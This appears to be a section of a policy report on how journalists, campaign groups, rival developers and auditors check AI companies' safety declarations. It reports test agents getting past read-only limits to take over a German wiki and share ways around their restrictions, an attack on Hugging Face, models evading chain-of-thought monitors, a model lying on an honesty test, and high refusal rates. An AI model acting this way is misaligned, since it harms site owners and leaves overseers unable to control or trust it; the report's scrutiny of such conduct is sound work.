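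For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the missing tiers probably deprived readers of little information. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3.

The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI had reported that Astra's chain of thought could reveal substantially less about misbehaviour than before. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests. Readers therefore had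 evidence pointing both ways, but not the company's conclusion in the form of a tier, which would have given them a definite claim to dispute.

California has not publicly announced a penalty over either charge. The lawsuit it filed in November concerns how OpenAI contained its test agents.

### Other companies' promises

The Midas Project's clearest case concerned xAI, because the company had set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI wrote in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so even with a precise limit, the company could dispute which models it covered.

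Google had made a vaguer promise to evaluate updates that brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, raising the mode's score on a reasoning test to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later that the company had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which made the group suspect that Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. The group could use Deep Think's performance to question Google's account, but could not confirm which model Google had used.

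### Scoring many developers at once

Two indexes, both updated in December 2025, compare developers more systematically. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the computing power used in training. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. New questions and newly included companies probably explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator developer Midjourney each scored 14.

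Several of the best-known developers received middling scores. The researchers suggested that these companies wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little incentive to lead. Top business schools are similarly reticent about their rankings.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than humans.

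The Transparency Index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. A developer that claimed to have run 20 safety tests when it had run five could earn the same credit as one that had run 20. IBM's score therefore doesn't show that its declarations are more accurate than anyone else's. The Safety Index goes further by having experts judge whether a company's practices are good enough. But the experts rely largely on the company's own account of them, so a convincing false declaration could raise its grade too.

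The indexes can still improve accuracy indirectly. A low score puts pressure on a company to disclose more, which gives journalists and former employees more statements to compare with the facts.

### Common templates and old versions

A common template would make missing information easier to spot. In September the Midas Project searched OpenAI's system cards for tiers from one of the company's frameworks, but the cards were organised around another. If California gave every developer the same form, with a space for its conclusion on loss of control, OpenAI would have to fill in the space or explain why it was empty, and nobody would have to argue about whether it had promised to publish a conclusion. A template would also help readers compare companies, though developers could respond with stock phrases unless it required specific facts.

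Old versions of a framework matter because a developer must keep the promises in force at the time of a release. OpenAI had dated its Preparedness Framework 15 April 2025 and listed the changes, so critics in February 2026 could quote the right text. When a company takes an old version offline, critics depend on copies saved by volunteers and commercial trackers.

Automated tracking of companies' policies needs human checking, and a saved copy of the original is much more useful than an automated summary. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors these policies, recorded a change to the Frontier Governance Framework on 7 September, but only links to other articles on the web page had changed, not the framework's commitments. ConductAtlas' *Tiered Model Risk Classification System* also describes four tiers, although the framework has three, and gets the risk categories wrong.

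### Who uncovered the "wiki incident"?

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered in 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming, and Reuters broke the story on 4 September. A volunteer moderator had deleted strange posts there as spam on 2 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, but did not publicly identify their source.

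The researchers concluded that OpenAI had given the agents a timed task of looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to web pages, but they found that a specially worded request to read a page on this wiki could also save text. They made more than 15,000 edits, using the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researchers found message boards partly by asking an OpenAI model where it would look for them if it went rogue. The researchers published their data so that others could check the analysis. Within hours, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had used the data to find more sites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported further finds the following week.

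The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it believed were OpenAI's, but no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

Two pieces of evidence suggested that OpenAI already knew about the incident. The wiki received visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 and 22 June, just before most of the activity stopped. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

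Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the story appeared and said more transparency was needed. OpenAI argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It said it was writing its own.

Outsiders could also compare the discovery with OpenAI's earlier statements. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI didn't mention the wiki in its 26 August technical report on the Hugging Face attack or in a reply to members of Congress five days later, and calls this a cover-up. Representative Pat Ryan, who had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, said the company had refused to answer, which, if done openly, would be less misleading than a reply that seemed complete.

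Officials may have known about the incident before the public did. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that existing US transparency laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

The researchers succeeded because the agents had written on public websites. Outsiders would have had no such evidence if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, so they probably could not have found all of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California.

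### What do outsiders gain and risk?

Campaign groups and journalists get more attention for exposing a famous company than an obscure one. Both of the Midas Project's SB 53 charges described here were against OpenAI, and the two indexes cover only 13 and eight companies. A small firm selling a program that grades job applicants may never attract a journalist's interest, even after the EU register opens. The earlier calculations gave outsiders the same chance of exposing any developer, but that chance may be substantial for OpenAI and close to zero for the small firm.

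Alarming findings also attract more readers and donations than reassuring ones. Few newspapers will report that a watchdog checked a company's promises and found that it had kept them all, so the public hears about violations without learning how common they are. Sydney Von Arx, one of the wiki researchers, doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the earlier incident. That may be right, since OpenAI would have had more than two weeks' warning, but nobody can test the claim, and it makes the discovery seem more important.

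Many critics also have a stake in the outcome. Nathan Calvin, who said OpenAI's disputed clause "doesn't look ambiguous to me", is general counsel of Encode, a campaign group that sponsored SB 53. The Future of Life Institute wants tougher regulation, and poor grades support its case. Funding does not always predict its grades, though. Elon Musk was an early donor, and the institute's panel gave his company, xAI, a D. Journalists also depend on their sources. The employees who spoke to Reuters may have had grievances, and reporters who want interviews with executives have a reason to soften their coverage.

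Outsiders make mistakes as well. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, two years too early. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reported that nobody noticed until late August, although the moderator had been deleting posts in June. Gallagher gives an "honesty rate" of 49 per cent for a later xAI model, but the argument requires a rate of lying. None of these errors changes the main findings. Readers can correct them from public records, but would find it harder to correct a false claim about what happened inside a company.

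Critics of a wealthy developer also risk legal costs. In 2025, during its court fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project and Encode. It demanded documents about their funding and communications, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Both groups denied that he funded them. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project. A subpoena can be a legitimate way to gather evidence, but answering one leaves a group with a handful of staff less time to read system cards. Watchdogs may respond by choosing safer targets or making only accusations they can prove from published documents.

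### How outsiders do on the four checks

| Check | What outsiders can do | What they have done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published the declaration? | Read its website; search the EU register once it opens | Reported that three OpenAI releases lacked risk tiers | Good |
| Does it agree with the developer's other statements? | Compare frameworks, model reports, advertising and old versions | Showed that OpenAI's explanation of its safeguards clause fitted the text poorly | Good |
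| Did the developer do what it says? | Follow public traces; use leaks and the developer's own admissions | Identified OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, but could not inspect its internal safeguards | Poor, unless the conduct leaves public traces |
| Is the risk classification right? | Test released models as ordinary customers; question the published evidence | Challenged OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but could not settle it | Poor for the most capable models |

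## Do rival companies expose each other's false claims?

Rival developers have seldom checked each other's safety claims in public, though they seem better placed to do so than journalists or campaign groups. They employ people who know how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, have the computing power to run thousands of tests, and may win customers if a competitor's safety claim turns out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025, and employees of both companies criticised xAI that summer for releasing a model without a safety report. No developer appears to have published tests showing that a competitor had put a model in the wrong risk class.

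### Why rivals keep quiet

Suppose exposing a false safety claim would move $40 million of profit from the guilty developer to its four rivals, split equally. Testing the claim properly costs $3 million, and one claim in five is false. The four rivals together would gain $5 million on average from a test. But a rival that pays for the test alone gets only a quarter of the benefit, so it loses $1 million on average and does better to wait for another rival to pay.

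The accused company can also retaliate by testing the accuser's models. Developers make similar claims based on similar tests, so a company that criticizes a competitor for relying on a multiple-choice biology quiz is open to the same criticism if it relies on one itself. A scandal might also lead customers to distrust every developer's reports, including the accuser's.

Companies can also retaliate in court. In August 2025 a federal judge let OpenAI pursue a claim that Elon Musk's attacks in court and the press were a "years-long harassment campaign" to help his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025). Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) explains that the claims concerned Musk's publicity for his attempts to buy OpenAI's assets. The ruling therefore doesn't show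 that criticising a rival's safety record is unlawful, but a company's lawyers might still advise against a public attack.

Companies can normally test only the models that a rival sells, and only on the rival's terms. They can't test a model before its release or inspect the safeguards around it. They do hire each other's engineers, who may know which promises their old employer broke, but using that knowledge is risky. xAI sued OpenAI for allegedly obtaining trade secrets from a former xAI engineer during recruitment. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*, 2026), but OpenAI still had to defend itself in court.

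### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models:

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | As well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
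| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards | Less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding invented facts | Refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering |

Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 the most robust of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's result for GPT-4.1 was especially useful to the public because OpenAI had chosen not to publish a safety report for that model. AINews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI had considered a report unnecessary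 because the model was not "frontier".

The exercise could not establish whether either company had classified its models correctly. OpenAI wrote that it was looking for worrying tendencies, not modelling threats in full or estimating the likelihood of real-world harm. Both companies had also relaxed some outer safeguards for the tests, so the results do not show exactly what ordinary customers would have encountered. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said improved on several of the weaknesses.

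Even a competent rival can misjudge another company's model. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader. Claude did well in another test, but OpenAI was replaying conversations its testers had designed to trick OpenAI's own models, so the test may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI explained both problems. A hostile rival could have published the uncorrected jailbreak score, and readers would have struggled to notice the error.

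Each company also knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. A company that needs a rival's permission to test the rival's models can lose access at any time.

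Developers can do some testing of competitors' models without such an exchange. In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of harmful behaviour by AI agents on its own models and on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its own models included Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected customers could use, while the competitors' models were commercial or freely downloadable, such as GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6. Anthropic was not checking whether its competitors' declarations were true, but a company that can run these simulations could also rerun many of the tests in a model report.

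### The missing report for Grok 4

xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025. At the launch Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), but xAI published no report on whether that expertise extended to weapons. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, the company had promised to be transparent about its risk assessments.

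Two safety researchers at rival companies publicly objected after xAI released Grok 4 without safety reports. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”* that Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless" and wondered whether xAI's tests would have shown a need for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions for *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

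The researchers posted under their own names, and their employers were open to similar criticism. Nolan points out that OpenAI and Google had released models before publishing the reports on them. Marks conceded that the two companies "have issues", but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found.

About six weeks after the launch, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, which suggests that Marks had asked the right question. Grok 4 scored between 60 and 71 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. Because of these abilities, xAI had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. It concluded that, with these and other safeguards, the model "overall presents a low risk".

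The criticism may have hastened the report, but xAI had other reasons to publish. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and the report mentions customers in the EU. xAI was also months late with a promised risk management framework, which it released with the report.

An independent critic did more than xAI's rivals to check its report, though any rival with a Grok account could have made the same checks. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful requests in its main test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, says that about a week later the model still complied with a plain request for instructions for making a nerve agent. The critic also noticed that xAI had removed the name of an outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, from the report without announcing the change. The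 report still cited "third-party testing" as evidence that Grok 4 was weaker at hacking than a human professional.

xAI went on publishing. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April, by which time California required such reports. Even so, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in its July 2026 safety index and moved it from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The rivals' complaint concerned a missing document, which xAI could fix by publishing one.

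### Have rivals disputed a risk classification?

The nearest case concerned Anthropic's claim that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic announced Mythos, which has strong hacking skills, in April 2026 and gave it only to a small group of business customers because it feared that criminals would misuse it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to TechCrunch's report *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos*.

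Altman was accusing Anthropic of overstating a risk, and regulators and campaign groups have little reason to investigate that kind of exaggeration. But outsiders could not easily judge whether he was right, because few people could use Mythos. In August OpenAI made a similar claim about its own model, Astra. It announced that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had better security.

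Fortune reported that a campaign group, rather than a rival company, raised the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the best-documented one about a model's safeguards. Hugging Face helped reveal the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, but it did so as the victim of the attack.

AI companies do criticize each other publicly, so politeness doesn't explain this restraint. In February 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials "clearly dishonest", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The commercials mocked advertising in chatbots, which OpenAI had just begun, and Anthropic could attack it without inviting the same criticism. But both companies publish risk classifications, so a fight over those could hurt either one.

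### Suing over a false safety claim

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a US federal law on trademarks and advertising, lets a company sue a competitor over a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), the statement must be likely to deceive customers and cause competitive injury, and it must be material, meaning that it could affect what people buy. Deceived customers cannot sue under the act (The Daily Record, 2025).

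The Lanham Act is stricter than California's SB 53 about false statements made in good faith. The Daily Record describes liability for false advertising as strict, so a rival does not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, and SB 53's good-faith exception would not protect the developer. Damages can also depend on lost sales, so they may be far higher than SB 53's maximum fine.

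A ruling about kitchen waste disposal units suggests how a false risk level might be material. Shops displayed the units by horsepower, and a false figure had put one in the "Heavy Duty" section when it was too weak even for "Medium Duty". According to Tushnet's *literal falsity can exist without bald-faced lies, 9th Circuit confirms*, the appeals court accepted that this would affect how customers compared products. A bank that buys only models below a certain risk level might likewise choose a different model if it knew the true level. The comparison is limited, however, because AI developers each write their own risk scale and have no standard unit like horsepower.

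A rival would also have to show that the classification was advertising. Courts generally ask whether a company made a statement to influence buyers, and a developer could say it published its model report because the law required it. That defence would be weaker if its sales staff sent the report to customers or its product page quoted the result. "Low risk" would also be harder to challenge, because it sounds like an opinion, than xAI's statement that Grok 4 answered 1 per cent or less of harmful requests, which is a factual claim that a competitor could test.

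No competitor appears to have brought such a suit over an AI safety claim. Musk made the best-known attempt to use the act against an AI developer, but his case concerned OpenAI's purpose. He accused OpenAI of posing as an open-source nonprofit while running a commercial business, according to the part of his complaint reproduced in *Musk Accuses Altman and Brockman of False Advertising and Misleading the Public*. The claim failed in May 2025 because any injury was to xAI, and "Musk is not xAI himself", according to *court holds Elon Musk couldn’t be deceived by statements he coauthored* (Tushnet, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether xAI could have sued in its own name.

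Disputes over AI advertising have so far tended to concern what products can do. *AI Washing and the Law*, published by BBB National Programs, which oversees advertising standards, cites a Google video that made its Gemini model look faster than it might be and Microsoft's productivity claims for Copilot. A company that sued a competitor over safety claims would have to open its own test records to the competitor's lawyers, which gives developers with imperfect records another reason not to sue.

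### Safety rules as weapons

Companies can also hurt rivals by lobbying for rules that would cost those rivals more to follow. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards.

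Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, replied that the extra staff and technology could create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, telling Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". By August 2026, OpenAI had already paid for many of the safeguards it wanted the law to require, and it said they had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A legal requirement would impose similar costs on its competitors.

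The burden on small firms depends on whom the new rules would cover. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, so start-ups would be exempt unless legislators extended those duties. Larger competitors that had not yet built such monitoring would bear the cost first. Kimura accepted that the proposal could both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary for safety. The monitoring would also make incident reports more accurate, since developers can report only the escapes they notice.

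OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied together. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies wanted lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI to face the same government reviews of their models, and raised alarms about Chinese open-source models. Equal reviews would help outsiders compare companies, but restrictions on open models could make that harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, warned in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would harm research, because researchers can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

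The alliance did not extend to a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent checks. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version with independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the findings. OpenAI later endorsed a weaker version.

### How rivals do on the four checks

| Check | What rivals can do | What they have done | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
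| Has the developer published the declaration? | Read its website | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI's missing report for Grok 4 | Good |
| Does it agree with the developer's other statements? | Compare it with advertising; sue under the Lanham Act | Altman accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's danger; no known suit over a safety claim | Fair |
| Did the developer do what it says? | Learn from former employees, at the risk of a trade-secrets suit | No known public case | Poor |
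| Is the risk classification right? | Rerun tests on released models | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but did not judge their risk classes | Fair for released models, poor for others |

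## Do outside auditors and employees see what others cannot?

Outside auditors and employees can see things that rivals, journalists and campaign groups cannot, such as unreleased models, unpublished test results and the arguments behind a risk classification. In spring 2026 the evaluator METR used this kind of access to discover that Anthropic had miscounted responses to a staff survey that supported one of its safety claims. But developers mostly decide which auditors get access and what they may publish, and employees who talk to outsiders risk their jobs.

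### What inside access adds

If a developer says its model gives no expert-level help in making a biological weapon, an auditor could test the model before its release and with the safeguards off, to see what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor could also check how many tests the developer ran. If it ran 20 and published the best five results, the other 15 should still be in its files.

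A developer's internal records can contain information that no outsider could learn from the model report. Incident logs would show whether test agents had escaped before. Meeting minutes might show that, a week before launch, a manager overruled three biologists who wanted the model put in a higher risk class.

An auditor can also read what a developer has good reason to keep secret, and so can judge whether the redactions in a public report are justified. METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance.

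### Four levels of assurance

"Audit" can mean anything from three weeks of testing to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For weeks or a few months: several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
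| AAL-2, moderate | For months: samples of test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | We repeated the company's tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | For years: every model and its inner workings, training data, internal messages about safety | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
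| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: all of the above, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident hardware records | The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its contributors thought the second would be feasible by mid-2026. They were unsure about the other two, but thought they might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They also called their cost estimates very uncertain.

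A first-level auditor takes most of what the company says on trust and mainly adds tests that a competent rival could run after release. A second-level auditor is much more useful against misreporting, because it can catch a developer that published only its best results or skipped a promised step. But second-level auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a developer that keeps two sets of records could pass.

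Even an auditor who misses most misreports could make misreporting unprofitable. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $14.8 million on average from a public misreport when outsiders had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. Suppose an auditor, independently of those outsiders, catches one such misreport in five and publishes the finding. The total chance of exposure rises to 28 per cent, and the developer now loses $3.2 million on average by misreporting. If the developer can stop the auditor from publishing, it again gains $14.8 million on average, less the auditor's fee.

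Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out these audits, so they stand to benefit from demand for them. But they are candid about what audits miss, and admit that a very skeptical party would not rely on even the third level when the stakes were very high.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might speed up dangerous science, including the building of more powerful AI. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months,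 given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on a confidential supplement from Anthropic. The supplement included the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also used Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions for an earlier review.

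Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers suggesting it might, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) said that counting this person as a "no" was a significant issue.

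The survey questions were a bigger problem. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50 per cent". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, which is not a very low risk, Anthropic would have obtained the same result. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. METR thought this might have nudged them towards lower answers, and that following up only with those whose answers implied more risk might have done the same.

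METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers would not rule that out.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model, and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A regulator or journalist who asked only whether the classification was right would have missed how weakly Anthropic had supported it. If Anthropic used the same method on a more capable model, it might get the wrong answer.

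METR's access was also limited. It received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so this part of the review was closer to the first assurance level than the second. Anthropic could also redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR wants to remove the general veto from future reviews. But as long as developers have a veto, published reviews may be more favourable than unpublished ones.

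METR published two versions of the review. One covers the report as it stood, which keeps the mistaken survey result on record. In the other, METR assumed Anthropic would correct the result and gave the company credit for doing so.

Access is improving, but it still depends on the developer's consent. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier work. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, received less scrutiny. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of it but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

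### Who should pay the auditor?

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor may lose clients by reporting bad news and gain them by being known as lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. It describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed the arrangement for half of the participating factories.

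Starting in 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors evidently did not take them.

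The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
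- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The old system continued at the other plants. The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors, to measure how often ordinary audits were wrong. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and placed 73 per cent just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

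Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant did not pay them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties.

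Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the parts support each other. Without back-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe whichever auditor it was randomly assigned.

An AI regulator could copy the central fund fairly easily by charging every large developer a fee. Random assignment is harder to copy, because few organisations can test a frontier model and there would be few to choose from. Back-checks are harder still, because competent testers of AI models may disagree, whereas two engineers with the same equipment should measure about the same amount of dust. A second team could at least check whether the first had run the tests it described.

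*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body that would inspect auditors' work, much as back-checks do, and could revoke their accreditation. It also recommends waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers. Such moves are common in this small field. According to the author list of the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, Cuéllar, who also worked on California's 2025 policy report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, has joined OpenAI.

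### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU already requires large online platforms and search engines to have their assessments of their own risks audited. Under its Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society. Every year they must also pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the act, and then publish the auditor's report with confidential parts removed. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and a company may not keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row.

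The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Gujarat's stricter limit of three years did not keep its auditors honest, so the European limit probably won't do much on its own. The Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the act was still a proposal, that platforms might capture auditors who depended on them for business. Critics also say the act sets few measurable standards, so auditors rely on benchmarks that the platforms supply, whereas Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit in milligrams to measure against. AI auditors also lack a measurable standard when a developer's framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

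### Which laws will require audits of AI developers?

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are the first in any American state, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Developers will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the published version of the auditor's report gives outsiders some chance to notice poor work. Because the auditor examines compliance rather than danger, a developer with a vague framework could pass every year while putting its models in too low a risk class.

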